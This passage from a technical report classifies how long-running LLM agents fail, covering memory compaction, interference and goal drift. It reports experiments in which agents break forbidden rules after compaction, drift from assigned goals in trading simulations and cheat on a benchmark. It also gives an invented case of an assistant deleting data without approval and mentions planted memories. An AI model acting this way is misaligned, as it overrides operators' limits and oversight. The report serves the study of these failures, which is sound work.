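|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | A growing history or memory loses or buries information the agent needs | The notes outgrow their limit, and the summary omits the rule about Olsen |
| Self-generated | The agent's own earlier outputs, actions or self-edits steer its later behaviour | The assistant wrongly notes that Olsen has approved all deletions, and relies on the note from then on |
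| Change | Something changes from outside: the world, the tools, the model or the instructions | A supplier renames the database field that the assistant uses to recognise duplicates |

The division between accumulation and change comes from Zhu and colleagues, who created AgingBench, a benchmark for agents with memory. Accumulation covers two of their four mechanisms of aging: the agent loses details when memory is rewritten, or a fact is crowded out by similar ones. The other two belong under change, because the agent either uses a value that has since been revised or loses knowledge through maintenance, such as a change of model. The change class here is somewhat wider than their class of discrete events, because it also includes slow changes such as a shift in what customers ask about.

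The self-generated class is a synthesis and has no counterpart in their scheme. Their benchmark, AgingBench, could not easily have revealed it, because the agent answers the test questions without writing to its memory. A wrong answer at one checkpoint therefore cannot mislead the agent at the next, as it can in a real deployment. These failures deserve a separate class because neither an outside change nor the length of the history accounts for the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

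Some cases, such as compaction, fall near the border between categories. Zhu and colleagues list compaction among routine operational events but place the resulting loss of detail under accumulation. It is simplest to classify such cases by what started them. If the harness compacts the context because the history has grown too long, the trigger is accumulation. If an engineer compresses or moves the memory to save money, the trigger is a change. The same approach works for changes in the world. If an agent deletes a file and later fails because the file is missing, the trigger is self-generated, but if another agent deleted the file, the trigger is a change because it came from outside the agent that failed.

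### A rule for assigning a case

Chillarege and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on an engineer's impression of where a problem came from. They argue that asking programmers what they corrected produces a measurement, while asking at what stage the defect arose only surveys their opinions. They also want a small set of mutually exclusive classes that covers every case. IBM finalized its scheme only after years of trials and eventually used it in around 50 projects, whereas the three classes here have had no such trials.

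What an engineer can do is rerun the failure. The following rule is a synthesis. It requires a copy of the agent's state from just before the failure and a sandbox, and each rerun alters only one thing:

1. **Undo outside changes.** Restore the model, tools, instructions and kind of task with which the agent last worked correctly. If it now succeeds, the failure depended on a change.
2. **Correct the agent's own contribution.** Replace its earlier mistakes with correct text of the same length, and reverse the effects of its own actions. If it now succeeds, the failure depended on a self-generated condition.
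3. **Restore lost information.** Put back any fact or instruction that has dropped out of the context, and cut text that buries it, but leave the agent's own mistakes in place. If it now succeeds, the failure depended on accumulation.

If only one rerun succeeds, the condition restored in that rerun is the trigger. If several succeed, the trigger is the condition that arose last, since it explains the timing. The others are contributing conditions, and the engineer should record them too. If none succeeds, the engineer can try restoring two or three conditions together. If the agent still fails with everything restored, it would probably have failed on the first day, in which case the failure did not emerge over time.

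The trigger in the database case was accumulation. There was no outside change to undo, and deleting the line "Next step: delete them" from the summary would probably not have helped, because the assistant would still have had a list of duplicates, an instruction to carry on and no rule against deleting. Restoring that rule would have made the assistant ask Olsen again.

As with the probes, each condition needs enough repetitions to compare success rates. Sometimes a rerun is impossible, for example because the supplier has withdrawn the old model or the harness has overwritten the old memory. It is then more honest to call the trigger "potential", a word borrowed from the road-vehicle standard.

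### Onset, persistence, malice and dormancy

A trigger's class leaves out several things an engineer needs to know, including how the trigger sets in. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, by Gama and colleagues (2014), distinguishes four patterns in data whose meaning changes over time, which can also describe triggers. Suppose an agent reads invoices. The onset is *sudden* if all suppliers adopt a new format on 1 March. It is *gradual* if they switch one by one, so that old and new invoices arrive side by side for months. It is *incremental* if the format changes in small steps, such as one new column at a time. It is *recurring* if a special format returns every December.

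A failure may appear suddenly even though its trigger developed gradually. The Patriot's timing error grew by 0.0034 seconds every hour, but the system kept tracking its targets until the resulting shift in its range gate reached 50 per cent, and then it lost them. A sudden failure is therefore not evidence of a sudden change. An operator who searches the log for an event on the day of the failure may find nothing relevant, or may blame an unrelated update.

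Avizienis and colleagues separately classify faults by persistence, as permanent or transient. A renamed database field causes failures until someone adapts the agent, while an hour-long tool outage ends by itself. With an agent, though, the effect may outlast the cause. If the assistant writes "the approval tool does not work" in its notes during the outage, that note may lead it to avoid the tool for weeks, even though the change that triggered the failure is over.

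A trigger may also be accidental or malicious. Most of the examples so far were accidents, but Avizienis and colleagues include deliberate faults in their taxonomy, such as *logic bombs*, code that does nothing until a certain time or event. A close equivalent in agents with memory is a *planted memory*, text that an outsider gets into the agent's stored notes. It has no effect until a later task brings it into the context, perhaps long afterwards. Although the text sits among the agent's own notes, the trigger counts as a change because both the text and the later task come from outside.

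Innocent faults can also have a long *dormancy*, in some cases several years, according to Chillarege and Bassin. But with a malicious fault, an attacker may choose the condition that ends the dormancy. If that condition is rare in ordinary use, months without a failure provide little reassurance, because the failure rate in normal operation doesn't measure the risk of a failure that an attacker can time. Passing tests drawn at random from past work provides little reassurance for the same reason.

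### When two triggers meet

The classes are hardest to apply when an event exposes a weakness that has built up slowly. In an invented case, a sales assistant stores the budgets of its clients. After a year it has hundreds of similar entries, and a search for one client's budget returns several others as well. The old model usually picks the right one. Then the company installs a new model, and the assistant starts to quote the wrong client's budget. Suppose tests with each combination of model and memory give these success rates:

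| | Small memory | Crowded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 90% |
| New model | 96% | 60% |

With a small memory, the new model performs slightly better than the old one. With the old model, crowding the memory lowers performance by only 5 points. Combining the new model with a crowded memory lowers it by 35 points, 31 of which appear only in combination. Those 31 points can't sensibly be divided between the two changes.

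Under the rule, the trigger is a change because the company installed the new model last, and the crowded memory is a contributing condition. If the company had installed the model in the first week, the assistant would have ended up with the same model, memory and 60 per cent success rate, but the trigger would have been accumulation because the memory would have filled up last. The class of the trigger therefore explains why the failure began when it did, but not everything that made it possible.

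Avizienis and colleagues observe that failures often turn out to stem from several faults that existed at the same time. They also note that an external fault can harm a system only if there is already a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets it in. In the sales assistant, the vulnerability is the crowded memory. The Patriot failure also had more than one cause. If the engineers had inserted the accurate conversion everywhere or nowhere, 100 hours of running would have made almost no difference. Even with the conversion in only some places, a restart every few hours would have kept the target inside the gate. The trigger was accumulation because the long running time came last, but the half-finished modification was just as necessary.

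Comparing only a fresh copy of the sales assistant with a long-running one would have been misleading. Both copies would use the new model and score 96 and 60 per cent respectively, so testers would suspect the memory and miss the update's role. To detect that role, they need a third copy that combines the old model with the current memory. Zhu and colleagues used a related control, pairing each run in which they replaced a model with an otherwise identical run in which they did not. However, they replaced only the model that writes the memory and kept the one that reads it, so their experiments do not cover cases like this.

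The remedy depends on the whole combination. If the company blamed only the update and went back to the old model, the success rate would return to 90 per cent, but the memory would keep filling up.

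## Failures from accumulated memory and context

The sales assistant's crowded memory did little harm until its model was replaced. But a growing history can also cause a failure without any outside change. The agent may have discarded a fact before anyone asked for it, lost it over repeated rewrites, or kept it among so many similar facts that it picks the wrong one.

### Choosing what to keep before the question is known

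An agent with limited memory must choose what to keep before it receives the questions that determine whether the choice was right. Zhu and colleagues call this the *write-before-query barrier*. Suppose the database assistant has noted 300 facts and its summary has room for 30. If every fact were equally likely to matter later, the assistant could answer one question in ten from the summary. A model can do better by predicting which facts will matter, but its predictions tend to favour the current task.

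*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) models the problem as a game. One player chooses which items to keep within a budget, and an opponent then asks a question that the first player must answer from those items alone. No selection is safe against every question, because the opponent can ask about something that was left out. Operators aren't trying to make the agent fail, and most of their questions concern recent work. But the rule about Olsen is close to the worst case, because the agent rarely needs it and does a lot of damage without it.

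Salle and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why rules disappear first. When a model writes a summary, it keeps the information required to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. The models left out many constraints even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for those that should persist.

Choosing what to keep in a summary gets harder as the history grows. When Wang and colleagues increased the length of the text being summarised from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed about the same length. On one set of agent sessions, the summaries kept about 90 per cent of the users' side constraints at 10,000 tokens, and a smaller share as the text got longer.

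When an agent loses a detail, the loss may not be visible in its output. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 unusual project rules, such as a limit of seven retries where the default is three. An agent that has lost the retry rule will probably use the default, and its code will look normal.

### Losing more with each rewrite

Small losses compound over rewrites just as a small risk compounds over sessions. If each rewrite keeps 95 per cent of the facts, only 36 per cent remain after 20 rewrites.

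Salle and colleagues measured such losses on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it cannot see. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or build on the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. About a third of the rules survived ten compactions, whereas hardly any would have if each compaction had removed as large a share as the first. The average number of missing rules probably rises more slowly after the first compaction because it combines very different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

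Rewriting can also distort a fact without removing it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this *semantic drift*, a term that Rath uses more broadly. For example, a note that a client "would slightly prefer morning calls" might become "prefers mornings", and then "only takes calls in the morning". The distortion goes unnoticed because each version is a fair paraphrase of the one before and nobody compares the last with the first.

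Lam and colleagues propose a framework and report no experiment, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) provides some evidence. It followed stored memories through repeated rewriting and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or complete. The records and settings varied between rounds, so the trend doesn't prove that rewriting caused the errors. In a more controlled test in the same paper, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models, while removing it raised the rate by 93 to nearly 100 points on questions that needed that memory. A distorted memory was therefore almost as damaging as a missing one, and it's probably harder to notice.

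*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated rewriting can make a model's memory worse. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without any memory. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the puzzles, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. Both memories came from the same solutions, so the difference must come from the order and number of rewrites. The model's errors included merging lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied.

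On a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 55.1 per cent after the first round to 38.5 after the tenth. Four newer models that managed their own memories showed a similar pattern. Each did better with memory at first, then fell 10 to 22 points below its peak. Some decline from a peak is to be expected, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, but three of the four ended no better than they had been without memory. (Some of these failures arose because a rewrite added a false lesson, not because it lost a true one. In those cases the trigger is self-generated.)

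Not every system declines this steeply. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put a different memory system through 20 rounds of consolidation, about ten times the usual number. Retention of rare facts and answer quality each fell by 12 to 13 per cent, and the share of invented content did not rise.

The difference may depend on whether the agent can go back to the original text. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster than the number of rewrites when each summary replaces its source, and stay roughly level when the agent keeps raw copies and can search them. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this, because agents that kept only raw records did about as well as those that also wrote lessons, and twice as well as those forced to turn everything into lessons. But a copy helps only if the agent consults it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file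 before each compaction and told the agent where it was, task scores did not improve.

### When the right entry is still there

An agent can fail to use a fact that is intact in its memory. In one of Zhu and colleagues' timelines, a user mentions that his library membership number is 46912. In later sessions he mentions the numbers of an uncle, a cousin and other people, a dozen in all. His own number has not changed and is still in the memory.

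A common kind of memory stores each exchange separately and gives the model only those whose wording best matches the question, ten in the example that Zhu and colleagues print. At first, few other entries resemble the one with the user's number. By the end of the timeline's 200 sessions, the correct entry competes with 12 about other people's numbers and six more that mention the library without giving any number. If it drops out of the top ten, the model receives plausible numbers that all belong to other people.

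Giving the model the entire history avoids the search but may not solve the problem. With a full 50-session timeline in its context, gpt-4o-mini answered only 8 per cent of factual questions correctly, down from 93 per cent after eight sessions. A newer model, claude-haiku-5.5, still answered 97 per cent correctly after 50 sessions. The harm from crowding therefore depends heavily on the model, at least when no search is involved.

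### Measuring four kinds of aging

AgingBench, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, measures these effects separately. It covers six scenarios: research, personal life, project decisions, software, a notebook, and a mixture of travel, shopping and email. They tested ten memory systems and six models in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. (The scenarios and models in the latest version differ from those in the first, so older citations may give other figures.)

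A program generates each timeline by inserting facts into ordinary conversations. In the main experiments, the user states all the stable facts in the first eight of 50 sessions, and the agent then answers questions about them at ten checkpoints. The program has a record of when every value was stated or revised, so it can score the answers by rule, without using another model as a judge.

Each of the four mechanisms has its own measure. *Compression* is the share of facts missing from memory at the end. *Interference* is the drop in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory. *Revision* is the share of changed values for which the agent gives an outdated value. *Maintenance* is the extra loss of stored facts after an operation on the memory. Here, that operation is replacing the model that writes the memory, which counts as a change trigger.

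The following results are for six of the ten systems, all using gpt-6-luna. Zero means no loss, and a negative number means the replacement reduced the loss.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG: stores every exchange and searches it | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS: sorts exchanges into pages, topics and a user profile | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
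| SimpleMem: extracts short facts and plans its searches | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed: the model edits a notebook after each session | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize: rewrites the whole memory after each session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating: keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

No system is best on all four measures. Consolidating gave the fewest outdated answers but lost almost every fact that never changed. MemoryOS kept all of those facts but gave an outdated value 85 per cent of the time. A single average would hide these differences, and the right choice depends on the job. A research assistant whose sources rarely change can tolerate poor revision better than a personal assistant whose user keeps changing plans.

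But the trade-off is weaker than the headline suggests. SimpleMem did fairly well on every measure in the table. With claude-haiku-5.5, the self-managed notebook had the lowest interference and revision losses of all ten systems, at 0.03 and 0.04, and came within 0.05 of the best on the other two measures. The results also varied a lot between timelines. Summarize's maintenance loss of 0.24 has a standard deviation of 0.50, so small differences in rank mean little.

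In the personal-life scenario, compression eventually removed a fact about the user. In session 4 she says she is loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. Summarize kept the line, but as the summary grew, the line moved from 40 per cent of the way through the text to 93 per cent. The harness cut off the end of any summary that exceeded its word limit, and the brand disappeared from the summary between sessions 30 and 35. From then on the agent mostly answered that it did not know.

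The notebook, run with the older gpt-4o-mini, lost the same fact in a different way. The notebook listed VelvetEssence as a "store", so by session 12 the agent named a neighbour's favourite cosmetics brand instead. The correct name was still in the notebook, so this was interference. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes, including this fact, and left five. The agent then confidently named a brand that the user's college roommate liked.

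Agents were especially unreliable at working out values from a series of updates. When Zhu and colleagues gave gpt-6-luna the full history and asked how many times a value had changed, it was right 92 per cent of the time when the value had gone through six versions and 6 per cent when it had gone through 30. They suggest keeping such counts in a structured record that the harness updates with each change.

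### Finding the faulty stage by substitution

To find out whether an agent's errors come from writing its memory, searching it or using what it finds, Zhu and colleagues replace these stages with perfect ones and see when the answers improve. They ask the same questions under three conditions:

1. The agent works as deployed, with accuracy $A_1$.
2. A perfect search returns the relevant items from the agent's own memory, with accuracy $A_2$.
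3. The model receives the relevant passages from the original history, with accuracy $A_3$.

The perfect search also returns the competing values and does not mark which is correct, so the model still has to tell them apart. The differences between the conditions account for all the errors:

$$1 - A_1 = \underbrace{(A_2 - A_1)}_{\text{read}} + \underbrace{(A_3 - A_2)}_{\text{write}} + \underbrace{(1 - A_3)}_{\text{use}}$$

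Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions after session 8 and the same 100 after session 50. These numbers are invented:

| | Session 8 | Session 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as deployed | 90 | 58 |
| Correct with perfect search | 94 | 70 |
| Correct with the original passages | 98 | 96 |
| Read errors | 4 | 12 |
| Write errors | 4 | 26 |
| Use errors | 2 | 4 |

The assistant now gets 32 more questions wrong than it did at session 8. Write errors account for 22 of these, read errors for 8 and use errors for 2. A better search could recover at most 12 of the 42 wrong answers at session 50, so the company should first look at what the assistant stores.

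The split depends on the order of the substitutions. No condition combines perfect writing with the agent's own search, so the 26 write errors measure what better writing would gain if the search were also perfect. With the existing search, the gain could be smaller. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the result to identify which stage to repair, not to divide the causes exactly. When a memory goes into the context whole, without a search, they count an error as a write error if the correct value is missing from the text and as a read error if the value is there but the model missed it.

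In one benchmark case, a user says that his budget app is PennyTrack and later that it works with ZephyrBank. He also mentions that a man called Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven systems answered that the user's app works with StarlingBank. Replacing their search with a perfect one corrected three of them. In Naive RAG, for example, the system's own search had found both banks but not the sentences that connected CoinWatch to Alex. The other three had failed to store the link between PennyTrack and ZephyrBank, so only supplying the original passages helped.

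### What a stronger model can repair

A better model improves only the memory stages that the model itself carries out. Switching from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-6-luna raised factual accuracy at session 50 from 8 to 94 per cent when the model read the full history, and from 19 to 87 per cent when it kept its own notebook. With Naive RAG, accuracy rose only from 58 to 62 per cent, because the model cannot use an entry that the search does not return.

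Even when the model writes the summaries, as in Consolidating, the design of the memory can limit the benefit. Consolidating's accuracy at session 50 was 7 per cent with gpt-4o-mini and 2 per cent with gpt-6-luna. The system normally limits a summary to 2 per cent of the words in the history it replaces, and no model in the study did well under that limit.

### Direct questions understate the problem

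Most memory tests ask for a fact directly, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" A real user is more likely to ask the agent to write to the nutritionist and expect it to know the name. Zhu and colleagues rephrased their questions as such tasks, and accuracy fell across the systems and scenarios they tested. The model could still complete the tasks when given the relevant passages, so trouble understanding the new wording explains little of the drop.

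The cause of the drop depended on how the model accessed the memory. When it had to search, an indirect request gave the search less information to match, so similar entries crowded out the right one more easily. When the memory was already in the context, the model more often overlooked the name while writing the email. Most of the failed drafts looked complete but had a wrong name or none, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information.

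AgingBench's main experiments ask direct questions and accept only a name or a number as the answer, which probably makes the scores too high and discourages the agent from admitting that it does not know. Other features may make agents look worse than they would in use. The 50-session timelines contain as many competing statements as the researchers would otherwise spread over 200 sessions, and few real users revise the same detail 24 times in 50 sessions. The background conversations also recur between timelines. AgingBench is therefore good evidence that the four mechanisms exist and differ between memory designs, but its percentages are not failure rates for deployed agents.

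### When compaction removes a rule

AgingBench mostly tests whether agents remember facts. For a company, losing a rule can be worse, because the agent may then do something it was forbidden to do. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how often this happens. A lost rule is also a specification problem, but it belongs in this section because the agent's growing history causes the loss.

Each test is one session that begins with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. The agent then works through a long series of harmless requests, the harness compacts the history, and the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's final action breaks the rule. Chen wrote nine such tasks and ran each three times on seven models under seven conditions, for 189 episodes per condition and 1,323 in all.

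No model broke the rule while it was still visible. After compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of episodes. The rate was 59 per cent for the two worst models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, but GLM-5.1 never broke the rule even after compaction. Without any rule, the models carried out the forbidden action 47 per cent of the time, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's protection. In a separate test, violations rose to 78 per cent after four rounds of compaction.

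Whether agents broke the rule depended almost entirely on whether the summary kept it. In a set of compacted sessions that a separate model checked, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 where it survived and in 38 per cent of the 315 where it did not. Chen also gave agents running on one model summaries written by another. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of episodes with its own summaries and 53 per cent with DeepSeek's, so its low rate came from how it summarised rather than unusual caution when it acted. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding about stronger models, since a careful agent cannot follow a rule that an earlier stage has removed.

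The type of rule mattered too. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for five organisational policies, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 points for four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. This is the paper's 8.3-fold gap. Models often follow the safety norms without a reminder because they were trained to, but they can follow a company's spending limit reliably only if it is in the context. The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact ratio is not, because it rests on 52 violations in 105 episodes against 5 in 84. Two more or two fewer violations of the safety norms would have made the ratio about 6 or 14.

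Chen invented the rules and the conflicting requests, and deliberately set a tight word limit for the summaries. When the limit was raised from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23 to 88 per cent, and the share that agents broke fell from 28 to 7 per cent. Real harnesses may allow longer summaries, and most rules are not directly challenged soon after compaction. The 30 per cent is best read as the risk when a forbidden request follows severe compaction. Chen also reproduced the effect with the memory components of several widely used agent frameworks, though still with invented tasks.

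### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is *constraint pinning*. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot alter, puts the exact wording back into the context after every compaction, and checks that it is there. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in all seven models. In a test with permitted requests, agents completed 99 per cent with pinning, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was part of the ordinary history, so pinning did not make them overcautious. A pinned rule also remained effective among 15 irrelevant ones.

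Putting the rule in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses preserve, worked equally well. But the operator must control that message, and many rules appear later, in a conversation, a memory or a document. Keeping the oldest part of the history also reduced violations to zero, but only because Chen's rules always came first. It would not preserve a rule that a user adds halfway through.

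Someone must recognise a rule before the harness can pin it. The database operator typed her rule as a clear sentence, which would be easy to copy. An expectation that she never stated, or that the agent had to infer from several corrections, would have no text to pin. Chen also found that outsiders can deliberately make rules disappear, and that pinning does not always protect against someone posing as the operator. An agent can also follow every pinned rule and still forget unpinned facts that it needs to do its work.

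### Evidence from real sessions

Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions between real users and Claude Code in which compaction had occurred. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that the users had given before compaction. The next summary omitted 19 per cent of them, or 24.5 per cent according to a second model that judged the same summaries.

Summaries omitted 6.2 per cent of the constraints about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The agent's own files usually show what it was building, but not how it was told to work or what it was told to leave alone. Wang and colleagues also found that summaries kept instructions about process least often, but their overall losses were much heavier. Salle and colleagues report that only about 17 per cent of constraints survived in Wang's study,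 which used mostly openly available models and very long histories. The loss rate evidently varies too much with the model and the harness for one figure to represent agents in general.

Performance scores may not reveal these losses. In Salle and colleagues' benchmark experiments, compacting more often did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although anti-cheating rules were disappearing from the summaries. A missing rule also does not always lead to a violation. Some agents cheated in those experiments, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot explain why. The researchers did not measure whether the omissions in the 44 real sessions affected the final work.

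Establishing that would require knowing which tasks went wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of IBM's work on agent memory, notes that production logs rarely include a reliable record of whether each task succeeded, so the tests it reports use a benchmark. It also describes a fault in which the code meant to write memories never ran. From outside, an agent with that fault looks much like one whose summaries are too short, but changing the summaries would not fix it.

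## Failures from the agent's own outputs, actions and self-edits

An agent's memory can also cause a failure by keeping something the agent should never have written. Suppose Olsen approves one batch of deletions, and the database assistant notes, "Olsen has approved deletions." In the next session it reads the note, deletes a new batch without asking her, and records that it had approval. After a week it has five such records, and each one makes the next unapproved deletion look more like normal practice. The notes stay within their size limit throughout, and nothing outside the agent changes.

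Every failure in this class involves a loop: what the agent writes or does becomes an input to its later decisions. A wrong answer stays in the context, a record of the work enters the memory, a deleted file is missing when the agent next looks for it, and some agents can rewrite their own instructions. The shortest loop occurs within a single context. Sinha and colleagues found an example, which they call self-conditioning, when models saw their own arithmetic mistakes.

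Whether a mistake dies out or spreads depends on how many further mistakes it causes. If each wrong record leads on average to $R$ more before someone removes it, one mistake eventually results in $1 + R + R^2 + \dots$ wrong records, counting the first. The total is two when $R$ is 0.5 and ten when $R$ is 0.9, and it keeps growing when $R$ is 1 or more. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. Applying it to agents is this report's own synthesis, and the experiments described here do not measure it directly.

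### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Goal drift* is a growing tendency to act on a goal other than the assigned one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated stock market. A language model manages an invented firm's portfolio, and the system message assigns it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, the model sees new prices and can buy and sell stocks. Every stock serves either the assigned goal or a competing one, such as maximising profit, so the trades show which goal the model is acting on.

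The researchers introduced the competing goal in two ways. The first was outside pressure, which included news about more profitable rivals, emails from unhappy stakeholders, distracting technical questions, and praise once the agent had begun to stray. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. The second was *goal switching*, in which the researchers used the system message to instruct the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. By then, more than 95 per cent of the portfolio was in profit-oriented stocks, so the agent had to notice that the condition was met and then reverse its own earlier trades. Only the goal-switching runs belong in this class, because drift under pressure alone has a change trigger in the outside pressure.

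One score measures drift through action:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal during the test, and $\phi_b$ is the share in a baseline run without pressure or switching. If the agent invests 80 per cent in line with the goal in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, the score is 0.2. A similar score measures drift through inaction by comparing how much of the final portfolio is still in stocks that serve the competing goal. An agent that ends with 5 per cent in such stocks in the baseline and 30 per cent in the test scores 0.25. The researchers averaged both scores over 20 pairs of runs.

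The four models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system message only stated the goal, outside pressure made all four drift. Action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than the other two when assigned the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. Adding an instruction to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one nearly eliminated this drift.

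The stronger instruction did much less to prevent drift after goal switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its actions in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. In general, the agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones, so checking only new trades would miss much of the drift.

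### Why the agents drifted

The length of the history explains little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message that repeated one token to the same length, nearly all the drift scores were much lower. They then restored the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these random replies, and it tended to be higher in models that had drifted more in the original runs. They took this as a sign that agents increasingly continue whatever pattern they find in their context as it grows longer. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

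The test with random strings has another weakness. An agent that copies them cannot call its trading tools, so it invests nothing and gets the maximum score. A high score therefore shows that the agent continued a pattern, but not whether it was pursuing profit.

In a third test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini each took over after the other's profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's history than when it continued its own. Sonnet invested against its assigned goal for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's history. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and Sonnet still drifted far less than GPT-4o mini regardless of which history each model continued.

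### Drift inherited from a weaker model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually increased it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

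Results were worse in the goal-switching handover. GPT-4o mini completed a first phase of 32 steps and ten more steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Drift was generally lower when the first phase lasted 16 steps.

These handovers resemble a company upgrading an agent's model mid-job. The new model receives the old one's transcript as its own history, so the drift may continue. In this classification, the trigger is still self-generated because the drift began before the upgrade. If the transcript had come from a separate agent, the trigger would count as a change.

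In a further test, each model built up its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues then changed the goal in the system message to low emissions without announcing the edit. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did well. The trigger for the failures was the change of goal, because it came last, but the agent's own earlier work was a contributing condition. That work was entirely correct, so an agent's history can contribute to a failure even when it contains no mistakes.

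Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system message stated that the budget included the stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues also found little connection between how well a model ranks system messages above user messages and how well it resists drift. For example, Qwen3-235B was fairly good at following the system message when a user message openly contradicted it, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift.

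The effect also depends on the task. The researchers built a second simulation in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. It is told to put insured patients first but pressured to put the most seriously ill first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after the pressure test, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did after goal switching. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference, but the models may also have tended to rank patients a certain way regardless of their instructions. In the stock market simulation, the pressure handover used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, so its results may partly reflect quirks of that run.

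### A changed goal or an imitated transcript

Neither study shows that an agent acquired a new goal. Arike and colleagues state that their claims cover only the model's behaviour, not its internal workings. The weights stayed fixed, so anything like a new goal had to depend on the text in the context and would have disappeared if the researchers had restarted with a clean context.

The best evidence that the agents' goals changed is their own answers when asked. Arike and colleagues combined goal switching with pressure, then asked each agent what goal it was following. In a large majority of runs, GPT-4o mini named one at odds with its assignment. But a model can infer that answer from its own recent trades, as an outside reader of the transcript could. Neither a changed goal nor simple repetition of past trades fully explains the newer models that bought the right stocks but kept the wrong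 ones, since they had stopped investing in the competing goal. Most likely, they understood the assignment but treated the existing portfolio as settled.

A better test, which neither study includes, would give a drifted agent, with its context intact, a different kind of decision, such as choosing an electricity supplier for the office. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal would choose the cheapest supplier. If the agent had only been continuing a pattern of trades, it would have no such pattern to follow and would probably obey its system message and choose the cleanest supplier.

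Until someone runs such a test, "goal drift" is best read as a description of behaviour. Operators more urgently need to know where the misleading text is stored. Starting a new session removes text that is only in the transcript, but if the agent has written "our priority is returns" in its memory, the drift will continue in the new session.

### Copying from past work

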